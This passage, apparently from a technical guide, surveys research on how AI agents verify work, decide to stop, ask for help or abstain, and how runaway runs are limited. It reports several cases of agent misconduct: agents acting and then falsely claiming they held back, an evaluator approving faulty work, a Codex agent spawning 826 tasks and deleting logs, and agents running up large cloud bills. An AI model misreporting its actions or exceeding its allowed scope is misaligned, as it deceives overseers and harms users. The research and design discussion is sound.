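| 2 | Pass | 22.6 | Check again |
| 3 | Fail | 1.41 | Check again |
| 4 | Pass | 6.70 | Check again |
| 5 | Pass | 31.8 | Check again |
| 6 | Pass | 151 | Accept |

Three passes in a row would have raised the ratio to 107, which is enough to accept the repair, while two failures at the start would have led to rejection. On average, the rule needs about 2.6 checks for a wrong repair and 3.5 for a correct one. An agent that always ran the same number of checks would need five to stay within the same error limits, and would accept the repair if at least four passed. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other rule with equal or lower error rates uses fewer checks on average, whether the repair is correct or wrong. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Sequential probability ratio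 test*, the test often uses at least 50% fewer checks on average than a rule with a fixed number.

An agent can't get the same reduction in checks by planning five and stopping early when the results look good. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a test designed for a fixed number of observations loses its guarantee if the reviewer may stop at any time, because each look at the results is another chance to be misled. Wald's ratio accounts for these repeated looks. If the repair is wrong, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however many checks the agent runs.

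The 1% is the share of wrong repairs that the rule accepts, but the share of accepted repairs that are wrong can be much higher. If only 5% of attempts are correct, 15% of the attempts that pass three checks in a row are still wrong, as in the table of required checks. A designer who expects most attempts to be wrong should set a higher boundary for acceptance.

Researchers have adapted the method to AI agents. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses Wald's test to decide how many trial runs it takes to tell whether an agent still performs as well as it did before. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies a related test while the agent is working, to end runs that are likely to fail. A verifier scores every step, and *E-valuator* uses a few hundred past runs to learn the ratio for the whole sequence of scores. Multiplying separate ratios for each step would be wrong because each score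 depends on the one before. On one data set, this approach kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. To be 95% confident of stopping at most 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it needs at least 59 successful past runs to set its threshold.

### Checks with the same blind spot

This arithmetic multiplies the results of separate checks, which is valid only if their errors are independent. Suppose that one wrong repair in ten has a fault that none of the checks can detect. Those repairs pass every time, so the true likelihood ratio cannot exceed 10, however many checks pass. An agent that assumes independence will still calculate a ratio of 107 after three passes and accept the repair. It will accept more than 10% of wrong repairs, rather than the 1% its calculation implies.

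Model judges overlap a great deal. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel as a whole did no better than its best member.

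Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous even to people, so the correlation may be lower on other tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges comparing pairs of AI answers provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Varying the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors.

Taking more judgements can even let slightly more wrong answers through. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Using the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of hard science questions, though, the same change cut that rate by a quarter. A team can find out whether extra judgements help by testing its judges on a sample of work whose quality it already knows.

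Until then, it is safer to count several passes from similar checks as little more than one, and to use a different method for the next check, as with the bug searches described earlier.

### A planner, a builder and an evaluator

Anthropic compared a single agent with a team of three agents by giving both the same one-sentence request for a program that lets people make retro video games. The team's planner expanded the request into a specification with 16 features, its builder wrote the code, and its evaluator used the running program through a browser, as a customer would. The evaluator scored each chunk of work on several criteria and returned it to the builder with a list of faults if any score fell below its threshold.

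The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the games didn't work because the characters on the screen didn't respond to the controls. The team's games were playable, though one character sank into a platform and a wall blocked the way through a level. Using the team cost more than 20 times as much as using the single agent.

Each ran only once, on one request, and the engineer who built the system judged the results. A second run of the single agent might have produced a working game. The comparison also can't isolate the evaluator's contribution, because the team also had a planner and a much larger budget.

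In early runs, Anthropic's evaluator found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. An engineer read its logs, found verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions. It took several rounds of this before the grading was reasonable. Anthropic found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a builder critical of its own work.

With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic moved the evaluator to the end of the build. Building a music program took about four hours and $124, and the evaluator still found important gaps, including a record button that didn't record. This time there was no single-agent run for comparison. Anthropic concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only on tasks that the model can't do reliably alone.

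Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran 155 tasks with Gemini-3 Flash in every role. The full team outscored a single agent by 15.7 points on the fifth of tasks where the single agent scored worst, but scored 7 to 10 points lower on the three-fifths where the single agent scored best. Some of this is probably chance, since the single agent's worst tasks include some where it was merely unlucky. But removing the verifier raised the team's average score by 5.5 points, so a poor verifier can be worse than none. Their verifier reviewed evidence that the coding agent had produced, whereas Anthropic's tried the program itself.

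### Who checks the verifier?

If an agent can't be trusted to judge its own work, someone has to establish that the verifier can, and this takes real effort. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tested whether agents could revive old software, found 28 defects in its own verifiers. Most of them rejected good work, and in all but one case the researchers had first blamed the model.

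Moving the problem to a verifier still helps if checking the work is easier than doing it. It may take days to find an input that crashes a program, but anyone can confirm the crash by running the program once on that input. Repairs for faults that can be reproduced on demand, and mathematical proofs written for a proof-checking program, are also easier to check than to produce. Even then, someone has to confirm that the test or the formal theorem captures what the user wanted. One verifier can also check thousands of runs, so its designers can put more effort into measuring and correcting its errors than they could put into each piece of work separately.

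Requiring the verifier to show its evidence also helps. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that returns a record of its checks along with its verdict. In one case, a benchmark had rewarded a program that broke the benchmark's written condition, and the system produced an example that anyone could run to see the failure.

Verifying is no easier than doing the work when the claim is that nothing remains to be found, as in those bug searches. A verifier would have to repeat the review to confirm that 100 files contain no security hole. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an economist's account of using AI to check theoretical work, notes that a verifier that fails to refute a claim hasn't shown it to be correct, and that the verifier would miss any error it shares with the proposer. Judging whether an essay is persuasive may take as much skill as writing it, and nobody can check today whether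 a redesigned page will keep customers next year.

Some parts of such tasks are usually easy to check. A program can confirm from the log that the agent opened all 100 files and that every hole it reported is real. In its closing report, the agent should say which parts a check confirmed and which rest on its own judgement, so that a person can decide whether to review the latter.

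## When to give up, ask or hand over

An agent whose repairs keep failing verification should eventually give up, because in practice repeated failure is evidence that the task can't be done. If every attempt had the same known chance of working, and the first was worth making, the agent should keep trying until it succeeded.

### How many failures are enough

Suppose there is an 80% chance that an agent can repair a fault. In the other 20% of cases it can't, for example because the fault is in a service it has no permission to change. If the repair is possible, each attempt has a 40% chance of working, regardless of earlier attempts. A working repair is worth $100, each attempt costs $5, and a reliable test shows whether the repair worked.

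By Bayes' rule, the agent's belief that the repair is feasible after $n$ failures should be

$$b_n = \frac{0.8 \times 0.6^n}{0.8 \times 0.6^n + 0.2}$$

The next attempt succeeds with probability $0.4\,b_n$, so its expected gain is $40 times the belief. This exceeds the $5 cost only if the belief is above 0.125.

| Failures so far | Belief that the repair is feasible | Expected gain from one more attempt | Gain minus the $5 cost |
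|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | $32.00 | $27.00 |
| 3 | 0.46 | $18.50 | $13.50 |
| 6 | 0.16 | $6.30 | $1.30 |
| 7 | 0.10 | $4.00 | −$1.00 |

The agent should therefore give up after the seventh failure. The table covers only one attempt ahead, which is enough here because a success ends the run and a failure can only lower the belief. Once another attempt isn't worthwhile, no later attempt will be.

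Before the first attempt, this plan is worth about $61, compared with about $52 for giving up after three failures and about $50 for persisting for up to 20 attempts. A limit of ten attempts is still worth almost $60, so the exact limit matters less than avoiding either extreme. Even under the best plan, about one in ten abandoned repairs was feasible.

An agent should also read its error messages. Suppose the first attempt fails with a notice that the folder is read-only, and failed attempts produce this notice 20 times as often when the repair is impossible as when it is possible. The agent's belief that the repair is possible then drops to 0.11, about as low as after seven ordinary failures, and the agent should stop trying.

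The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent of the earlier ones. If an agent submits the same edit twice, it learns nothing from the second failure. If it learns from each failure, its chance of success rises, and the seven-failure rule may make it give up too early.

### Judging a source useless and still using it

To follow such a rule, an agent has to notice that its attempts are failing and then act on that. Zhang and colleagues separate these two abilities in their study of agents that kept querying a useless source.

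The agents answered HotpotQA questions by searching a collection of ten paragraphs, two of which held the necessary facts. They had eight actions, including the final answer. To make the source fail, the researchers replaced its result with a paragraph from another question's collection. In some runs the source never failed, and in others it failed throughout, recovered after one, two or three results, or began failing at the third. An agent therefore couldn't do well by always leaving at the first bad result or by never leaving.

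After each result, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the agent in the copy whether the result was useful or useless, and then discarded the copy so the question could not influence the run. The agents almost always called a failing source's results useless. But even after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one of 284 questions. When the researchers made it answer at that point, using what it already knew, it got 114 of the 284 right.

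An agent that stops after many useless results may only be responding to the time, because useless results accumulate over a run. The researchers therefore compared runs at the same step. Suppose two runs have each produced four results. In one, the agent judged all four useless. In the other, it judged the second useful and the last two useless. An agent that acts on accumulated evidence should stop more often in the first run, while one that stops at a fixed step or near a deadline should stop equally often in both. The four open-weight models that ran without special training for search stopped slightly less often after four useless results.

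Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances on a failing source, which might explain why it kept searching, but overestimation can't explain why the other agents did. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering.

#### What instructions changed

The basic instructions didn't mention the eight-action limit or that unanswered questions counted as wrong, so it could have been reasonable to keep searching. The researchers tried several additions to the instructions. "Small models" here means the three with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

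| Addition | Effect on stopping |
|---|---|
| Permission to answer from memory | Two small models barely changed. Qwen3-8B stopped sooner, often before a source that would have recovered had returned anything real. |
| The limit, a countdown, and a warning that no answer counts as wrong | Small models answered much more often, but mostly on their last action. |
| The rule "answer after five useless results in a row" | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it partly. Two small models did not. |
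| A price for each search, along with the limit | Small models still waited for the last action. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question, whatever the evidence. |
| A running count of useless results | None of the three small models stopped because of the count. |

Doubling the limit to 16 actions showed that the countdown had been making the small models stop and answer when a source was failing. They now typically answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made roughly twice as many searches but got no more answers right.

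Enforcing the rule in the harness was the only condition in which every model tested stopped in line with the evidence. After five judgements of "useless" in a row, the harness removed every option except answering. Agents had the judgements, the rule and the count in various other conditions, but they didn't reliably use them to decide when to stop.

The harness enforces the stopping rule, so the rule's effect on results is more informative than its effect on stopping. The rule raised average success across the six kinds of source by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four open-weight models and Claude Haiku 4.5. On a source that failed throughout, Haiku went from answering no questions correctly to answering 38% correctly. The rule also did better than one that received "useless" signals at random steps, so its timing mattered. But a simple program that counted the words each result shared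 with the question worked about as well as the agents' judgements.

The enforced rule did not always produce the most correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 33% correct with the countdown and 24% with the enforced rule, partly because it often answered too early without the countdown. Haiku also did better with a stated price than with the enforced rule. If searches are free and the deadline is fixed, waiting until the end does little harm. The enforced rule is more useful when each search costs something or when nobody has set a sensible deadline.

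Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception because, without help, it answered somewhat more often after a longer run of failures at the same step. But it still used up all its actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. This result comes from only 100 questions, and the whole study uses tiny collections, simulated failures and mostly small models. It doesn't show how often a current coding agent would persist like this during a long repair.

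### Handing over to a stronger system

The feasibility example treated giving up as worth nothing. If the agent can hand the task to someone else, stopping has a value of its own. Let $V$ be the value of success, $c$ the cost of an attempt, $p$ its chance of working if the task is feasible, and $S$ the value of the best way to stop. If $S$ stays the same after each failure and is less than $V$, another attempt is worthwhile only while

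$$b > \frac{c}{p\,(V - S)}$$

Suppose a person can always complete the repair, even when it is impossible for the agent. If the person's time costs $60, handing over is worth $40.

| Person's cost | Value of handing over | Belief needed for another attempt | When to hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $40 | 0.21 | After six failures |
| $20 | $80 | 0.63 | After two failures |
| $10 | $90 | More than 1 | Immediately |

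If the task might be impossible for the person too, each failure also makes handing it over less valuable, and the agent has to account for that when it compares its options.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out a similar decision for a small "junior" model that can pass a question to a stronger "senior" one while it is still writing an answer. The calculation uses four costs and probabilities:

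- $\kappa$ is the cost of each step the junior takes.
- $\gamma$ is the cost of handing over, including any delay.
- $L$ is the loss from a wrong final answer.
- $q$ is the chance that the senior answers correctly.

Let $b$ now be the junior's estimated chance of answering correctly, and suppose it has taken $t$ of $T$ steps. Handing over costs $\gamma + (1-q)L$ on average. Finishing alone costs $(T-t)\kappa + (1-b)L$. If those were the only options, the junior should hand over when

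$$b < q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\kappa}{L}$$

A more reliable senior or a cheaper handover raises this threshold, and so does having more of the answer left to write.

The junior has a further option, which is to take one more step and then decide again. Shaikh includes it by working backwards from the last step:

$$V_t(b) = \min\big\{\gamma + (1-q)L,\ \ \kappa + \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(b')]\big\}$$

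Here $V_t(b)$ is the lowest expected cost from step $t$ on, and $b'$ is the junior's belief after the next step. At the last step, the options are to hand over or submit the answer. The best policy uses a threshold at every step, which can rise or fall over time. The proof assumes that the signals at different steps are independent given whether the junior will succeed, which Shaikh acknowledges is false for real text.

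In a simulation with 40 steps, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.15 for a handover and 0.002 for each step. The junior is right 60% of the time and the senior 90%. The simpler formula sets a threshold of 0.83 at the first step, so it hands over 62% of questions almost immediately. The full calculation keeps the threshold below 0.1 until the last step, where it jumps to 0.75. Waiting is worthwhile because another step adds very little penalty and may show that the junior is on the right track.

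The full calculation got 96.0% of answers right and handed over 40% of questions, compared with 93.4% and 68% for the simpler formula. But a single threshold, tuned in advance and used at every step, did almost as well, getting 95.8% right with the same amount of computing. Accuracy exceeded the simulated senior's own 90% only because that senior was equally good at easy and hard questions.

Overconfidence did more damage than a crude threshold. An overconfident agent asks for help less often even though it needs more of it. When Shaikh made 30% of the junior's wrong answers look like right ones, the junior handed over fewer questions and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%.

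Shaikh also tried the idea on 257 short programming tasks with two real models, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B and 7B, but used a constant threshold instead of the full calculation. The junior alone solved 62.3% of the tasks. With a threshold of 0.5, it handed over 37% of them, on average less than a third of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7% while generating slightly fewer tokens than the junior alone. Letting the junior finish every answer before deciding whether to hand over took about 40% more tokens for the same accuracy. Comparing token counts with the junior alone favors the pair too much, though, because each token from the larger model takes more computation.

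The senior solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the junior got wrong. The tasks an agent hands over tend to be the hard ones, so a designer who assumes the senior will solve them at its average rate will overestimate the value of a handover.

### Asking a person

An agent may be able to finish the work itself if somebody answers one question. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents notice when they need to ask. They took 300 coding and database tasks and planted three to five gaps in each, such as a missing value, an ambiguous request or two contradictory instructions. One request asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated person questions, and the person supplied the missing detail if the question addressed a planted gap.

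When given all the details, four models solved 86 to 91% of the database tasks and 67 to 85% of the coding tasks in at least one of three tries. When they had to ask for the details, they solved 5 to 39% of the database tasks and 1 to 9% of the coding tasks. The test exaggerates the effect of a missed question in ordinary work, because an agent could pass a task only by resolving every gap in it. But agents also left many individual gaps unresolved. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved the most, at 61%, while GPT-5.3-Codex resolved 14%. On the coding tasks, no model resolved more than 37%.

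The GPT models rarely noticed a gap, so they proceeded on wrong assumptions. Claude often noticed, but in 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed under "alignment", it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. The search agents also reached the right judgement and then ignored it.

An agent has to be able to pause and ask questions in the middle of a task, not just at the start, because many questions arise only once it has looked at the data or code. When Claude saw only the description of the database tasks and couldn't explore the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%.

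### Knowing when not to act

Sometimes an agent should decline a task as given, at least until the user clarifies it. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated workplaces. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail that determines whether the agent should act. In one pair, for example, the agent has to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. It should hold back in the task where the official registry lists 2025 instead.

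Some reasons to hold back are clear from the start, such as a missing detail, contradictory requirements or a missing tool. Others appear only during the work, when a tool fails, two sources disagree or a new risk emerges. Agents can be tested on pairs of tasks, with one version they should complete and one where they should hold back. An agent passes the second version only if it avoids the harmful action and tells the user that it is refusing or needs clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses fails one version of every pair, so it gets no pairs right.

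The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both halves right in 59.5% of pairs, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back. They were best at noticing that they lacked a necessary tool and worst when two sources conflicted. In 74% of the cases where a problem emerged during the work and the agent failed to hold back, the agent had already seen the evidence in a tool's output.

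More capable models were not reliably better at abstaining. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than older ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at holding back. Within a model, passing one half of a pair was slightly associated with failing the other. Liu and colleagues conclude that abstention is largely independent of the ability to solve tasks. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the "act" score records whether an agent went ahead with the required actions, not how well it did the whole task. A model that is more inclined to act will do better on one half and worse on the other, even if greater ability helps with both. The results still show that a high completion score is a poor guide to whether an agent will hold back when it should.

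*Agentic Abstention: Do Agents Know When to Stop Instead of Act?* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026) studies both whether and when agents stop. According to Liu and colleagues, the study adapted three existing tests, covering online shopping, command-line work and question answering. Some tasks became impossible because the request was unclear or rested on a false premise. Others became impossible because of the environment, as when a shop doesn't stock the item or a program needs something that isn't installed. An agent may have to search for a while before it can know that an item is missing, so measuring the delay can identify agents that decide correctly but long after they had enough evidence. Zhang and colleagues point out a difficulty with this design. The agents have a fixed number of searches, and their own results show that agents can treat such a limit as the time to stop. Changing the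 limit would show whether an agent was responding to the evidence or to the limit.

### Giving up too readily

A rule that prevents endless retries will also make agents abandon some tasks that another attempt would have solved. In the search study, the enforced rule stopped agents after five useless results. When the source was set to recover right after the fifth, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41% to 20%. The researchers had chosen this limit for sources that recover after at most three failures, so a designer needs to know how long real outages last before copying it.

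An agent that gives up on one tool may still be able to finish the task another way. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, distinguish three situations that can look the same after one failed call: the same tool will work on a retry, only a different tool will work, or there is no way left to finish the task. They made tools fail in simulated customer service and similar tasks. Across seven models, the failures lowered the success rate in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 47 percentage points.

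They then gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, notes on how to recover from errors. The notes included a list of which tools could replace which, advice on when to retry, check or escalate, and figures for how often past runs had recovered from each kind of error. On retail tasks with failing tools, success rose from 20% to 37%. The recovery rates are close to the inputs required for the feasibility calculation, but most of the benefit came from the list of alternative tools and the advice. Before giving up, an agent should therefore check whether it has another approach available as well as how often the current one has failed.

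These results cover only tasks the agent could still complete, because the tests gave no credit for correctly giving up. The researchers also did not reward giving up during training, because such a reward might have taught the model to stop too soon.

The search study shows that agents don't always take an available alternative. When the researchers added a slower backup search that always worked, Qwen3-32B usually switched to it after the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched by its fourth action on only 17% of questions, and it answered 5% of questions correctly. Disabling the failed search after five useless results raised the share of correct answers to 22%.

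Agents can also ask too many questions. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four out of five gaps has probably taken more of the user's time than it saved. Trinh and colleagues account for this with a score that combines the share of gaps an agent resolves with the share of its questions that are relevant. This agent resolves 80% of the gaps, but only 8% of its questions are relevant, so it scores about 15 out of 100.

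A designer can estimate the value of a question in the same way as the value of a test. Suppose the agent is 70% sure that the user wants the login to refuse expired passwords instead of offering a reset. A wrong guess would cost $50 to correct, and interrupting the user costs $10. Asking avoids an expected loss of $15, so the agent should ask. If it were 90% sure, asking would avoid an expected loss of only $5, so it should proceed without asking and mention the assumption in its report.

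### Leaving the work in a safe state

An agent that stops halfway can leave the user worse off than if it had never started. In one of the *AGENTABSTAIN* tasks, the user wants to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. Asking for clarification at that stage is still right, but the user may now have no seat.

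Unfinished changes affect the decision to stop because they lower $S$. Suppose the agent has taken the login service offline to repair it, and leaving it offline would cost the user $30. Stopping is now worth −$30, so the belief needed for another attempt falls from 0.125 to 0.096. After seven failures the belief is still just above 0.096, so the agent should try an eighth time. But if it can restore the old version for $1, it should do so and stop after the seventh failure, as before.

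An agent should avoid this position by doing the checks that might rule out the task before it does anything it can't reverse. For the flight, this means resolving any doubt about the instructions and confirming that a suitable seat exists before cancelling. For the repair, it means checking permissions, saving a working version and editing a separate copy, so that the live service stays unchanged until a repair passes its tests.

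If the agent still has to stop early, it should usually undo its temporary changes and keep useful partial work where it can't affect anyone. Undoing a change can also cause harm, for example by erasing edits a colleague has since made to the same file. Before undoing a change, the agent should compare the current state with the one it left and, if they differ, ask what to do. Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, may be impossible to undo, so the agent has to report them and suggest a way to limit the damage.

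Agents can't be relied on to make such reports accurately. In Liu and colleagues' tests, when agents should have held back, they did so and told the user in 59.9% of runs. In another 17.8%, they avoided the harmful action without clearly refusing or asking for clarification, which could leave the user waiting for work that would never arrive. In 2.6%, they took the action and then claimed to have held back, which is the worst outcome for the user because they have no reason to look for damage.

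For this reason, the harness should compile the list of changes from its own log. The agent can then explain the obstacle and the help it needs, as in an escalation ticket. For a handover between models, Shaikh recommends passing on the partial reasoning, the tool calls with their results, and any evidence the junior model has found, so that the senior model doesn't have to start again. Restoring files and writing a report both take steps, so the agent should set aside some steps for them before its last attempt.

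## Runs that do not end, and the limits that end them

An agent that never decides to stop keeps working until something outside it ends the run. Runaway runs have several causes, and a limit that stops one kind may not stop another.

### How runs get out of hand

The simplest cause is repeating an action that keeps failing. One widely retold case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Pogorelec (2026) covered the report for the news site Help Net Security in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) describes the case in more detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

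A financial company assigned an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger and gave it permission to read and change the company's billing databases. The agent found a corrupted null value (a null marks an empty field), and its tool for formatting the record failed. It kept trying to correct the record and made more than 15,000 calls to paid services in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the agent also disrupted live transactions, all without interference from an attacker.

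These figures work out to more than four calls a second, at about $3.30 each. At that rate, a limit of 100 calls per record would have ended the run within half a minute and cost about $330.

Runs can also use many tokens while the agent is only waiting, because the model rereads the whole conversation at every step. *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, a report by the software company Relux Works on its own logs, describes a Codex agent that was waiting for other agents to finish. Codex's goal mode started a new turn 0.03 seconds after the last one ended, so the agent kept checking on the other agents. In 48 minutes it went through 173 turns, each rereading 120,000 to 470,000 tokens, until the model's provider refused further requests.

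Relux Works ran 3,808 Codex sessions between July and September 2026, and the 52 that used goal mode accounted for half of all input tokens. Some of that was probably useful work, since people tend to use goal mode for long tasks. Most of the tokens were text the provider had recently processed, for which OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price. Even so, an agent can wait for other agents without using any tokens if the harness wakes it when they finish. Relux Works recommends giving the agent a way to pause, having it wait for all the other agents with a single call, and putting a budget on every goal, though it had not yet tested these changes at scale.

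Two agents can keep each other going even if each one stops properly. Suppose one agent edits the login code whenever it receives a review, and another reviews the code whenever it changes. Each run ends after a few steps but starts the other agent. A step limit on each run won't end the loop because the count restarts with every run, so the pair needs a limit on the total steps across both agents' runs.

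An agent can also multiply the work by handing parts of it to subagents. If every agent may start three subagents, down to five levels below the first agent, one request can produce 364 agents. With a limit of 40 steps each, they could take 14,560 steps in total.

Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, reports one user's account of asking Codex to check part of a user interface. The agent created 826 child tasks, which spread into server code, security audits and release work, at an estimated cost of $78,000. This is weak evidence, because it is a secondhand report of one case and the agent had deleted most of the logs. If the figures are right, the average task cost about $94. A limit of $100 per task would not have stopped the average one, so the limit has to cover all the tasks that grow out of one request.

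Some agents keep going because they don't detect that they have succeeded. This may have happened in many of the repair runs Cim and colleagues studied. When actions cost money, repeating one that worked can be as expensive as repeating one that failed.

That seems to have happened on DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running the technology behind the internet. In *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, Lan Tian (2026) describes first-hand an agent that asked to join in May 2026 to index the network. The agent wrote that its user had given it until the following week, when its access key for Amazon's cloud service would expire.

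According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the agent rented five servers with 48 processors each, plus other equipment, for a job that DN42 members thought a $5-a-month server could handle. It then submitted the same setup template repeatedly, which duplicated the whole system. The operator found out a day later from a card charge of $6,531.30, which Amazon eventually reduced to $1,894. Lan Tian also describes other people's attempts to waste the agent's network traffic and trap it in useless work, which may have added to the bill.

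A limit on consecutive errors would probably not have helped, because each new copy of the system would have counted as a success.

### Finding unbounded loops in code

In some projects, nothing in the code guarantees that a run will end. Hou and colleagues built a scanner that can check for this problem before anyone uses the agent. It looks for what they call infinite agentic loops, which are paths through the code that can keep triggering model calls, tools or other agents with no effective limit. They list several forms of these loops, including retries, tools that call the agent again, and agents that delegate to each other.

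The scanner works in three stages:

1. It translates the project's code into a common set of facts, such as where the code calls a model, what makes it repeat, what it adds to the stored conversation, and which limits it sets. Different frameworks express these things in different ways, and the scanner covers eight of them.
2. It links the facts into a graph. This includes connections that the framework makes behind the scenes, as when it sends a tool's result back to the model or passes control to another agent.
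3. It searches the graph for cycles that include a costly action or make the stored conversation longer, and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle.

In a project called Bisheng, for example, the code calls a model in a loop that ends only if the model stops requesting tools. Each time the model requests a web search, the code adds two messages to the conversation and calls the model again. The code's "break" command exits only a smaller loop inside the main one.

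Loops like this use more tokens per step the longer they run. If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the model rereads the whole history every time, 40 steps take about 1.6 million input tokens, while 400 steps take about 160 million, almost 100 times as many.

Most popular frameworks include a step limit, but Hou and colleagues explain that developers sometimes leave it out, set it to a value that has no effect, or attach it to a part of the program that doesn't repeat. An outsider can exploit this by sending the agent a document or request that keeps it retrying.

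A scan of 6,549 repositories of agent code reported 74 possible loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. With a precision of 91.9%, a developer who gets a warning should take it seriously. The affected projects make up less than 1% of the repositories, but the true share could be higher because precision doesn't measure how many loops the scanner missed. A confirmed loop means only that the code allows a run to continue indefinitely, and many of these agents may normally stop without trouble.

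The study leaves out agents that keep acting without making progress, unless the cause is visible in the code. An agent in a loop with a good limit could still make a different useless edit at every step until it reached that limit.

### Letting a model end the run early

Ending such a run before it reaches the limit requires judging whether the agent is making progress. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of using a language model for this. The intrinsic method adds an instruction to the prompt that allows the agent to exit. The extrinsic method separately asks the same model after every step whether the run should end, and the model answers yes or no.

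They tried both methods with four older open-weight models in five text-based environments, which included household tasks, science experiments and games. Runs lasted up to 40 steps. Two new measures capture the benefit and the harm:

- **Redundancy steps** are the steps an agent takes after it last completes a new subgoal. If it completes its third of four subgoals at step 12 and is still stuck when the run ends at step 17, it has five redundant steps. A run that completes no subgoals counts as entirely redundant, and a successful run has none.
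- **Progress degradation** is the share of subgoals lost by leaving early, compared with a run without early exit. If the agent would have completed all four subgoals but leaves after three, the loss is 25 percentage points. If it does better with early exit, the loss is zero.

Progress degradation counts gains as zero, so random differences between runs can inflate it. When Llama 3.1 70B used both methods on household tasks, its average progress rose from 81.1% to 84.0%, but its progress degradation was still 5.8 points.

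Early exit usually reduced redundancy, often by half or more. Its effect on success varied much more, as these results for average steps and tasks completed show. In the last column, a run ended only if the separate check signaled an exit and the agent then confirmed it.

| Model and tasks | No early exit | Instruction to the agent | Separate check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, household | 19.0 steps, 76.1% | 13.8 steps, 61.2% | 13.4 steps, 70.2% | 17.0 steps, 80.6% |
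| Mistral 24B, household | 25.9 steps, 58.2% | 17.4 steps, 31.3% | 20.5 steps, 57.5% | 25.7 steps, 57.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, moving around a grid | 27.1 steps, 41.1% | 25.6 steps, 41.1% | 6.6 steps, 16.1% | 25.1 steps, 46.4% |

Lu and colleagues describe the loss in performance as minor, but it was minor for only some of these combinations. The instruction nearly halved Mistral 24B's success on household tasks, and the separate check lowered Llama 3.1 8B's performance on the grid even more. Requiring both to agree was safer but saved few steps. A designer would therefore have to test each method on the intended model and tasks.

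Counting steps also understates the computation that the separate check requires. The check cut Llama 3.1 70B's average run on household tasks from 19.0 steps to 13.4, but with a check after each step, those 13.4 steps need almost 27 model calls. Checks take less computation than ordinary steps because their answers are very short, but the model still has to read the history. Checking every two to five steps, which the researchers suggest as an option, would reduce the added computation. If the agent controls a robot, each wasted step also uses energy and wears out parts, so frequent checks may be worthwhile.

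The most promising result came from giving the steps saved by an early exit to a stronger agent. Together, the two agents achieved more than the original agent did alone in the same total number of steps.

### What each limit misses

A model's judgement can fail in either direction, so the harness also needs a budget cap that it enforces whatever the agent believes. The usual choices each have a gap:

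| Limit | Useful against | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Long loops of similar calls | A single expensive step, such as renting five large servers |
| Time | Commands that hang, and endless waiting | Fast spending, such as $50,000 in under an hour |
| Tokens | Conversations that grow at every step | Anything the agent buys through a tool |
| Money | Any charge the harness can price in advance | Charges that appear late, and harm without a price, such as disrupted transactions |
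| Repeated-action detector | The same action with the same result | Retries that differ slightly each time |
| Progress monitor | Varied activity that achieves nothing | Useful work whose results take a while to appear |

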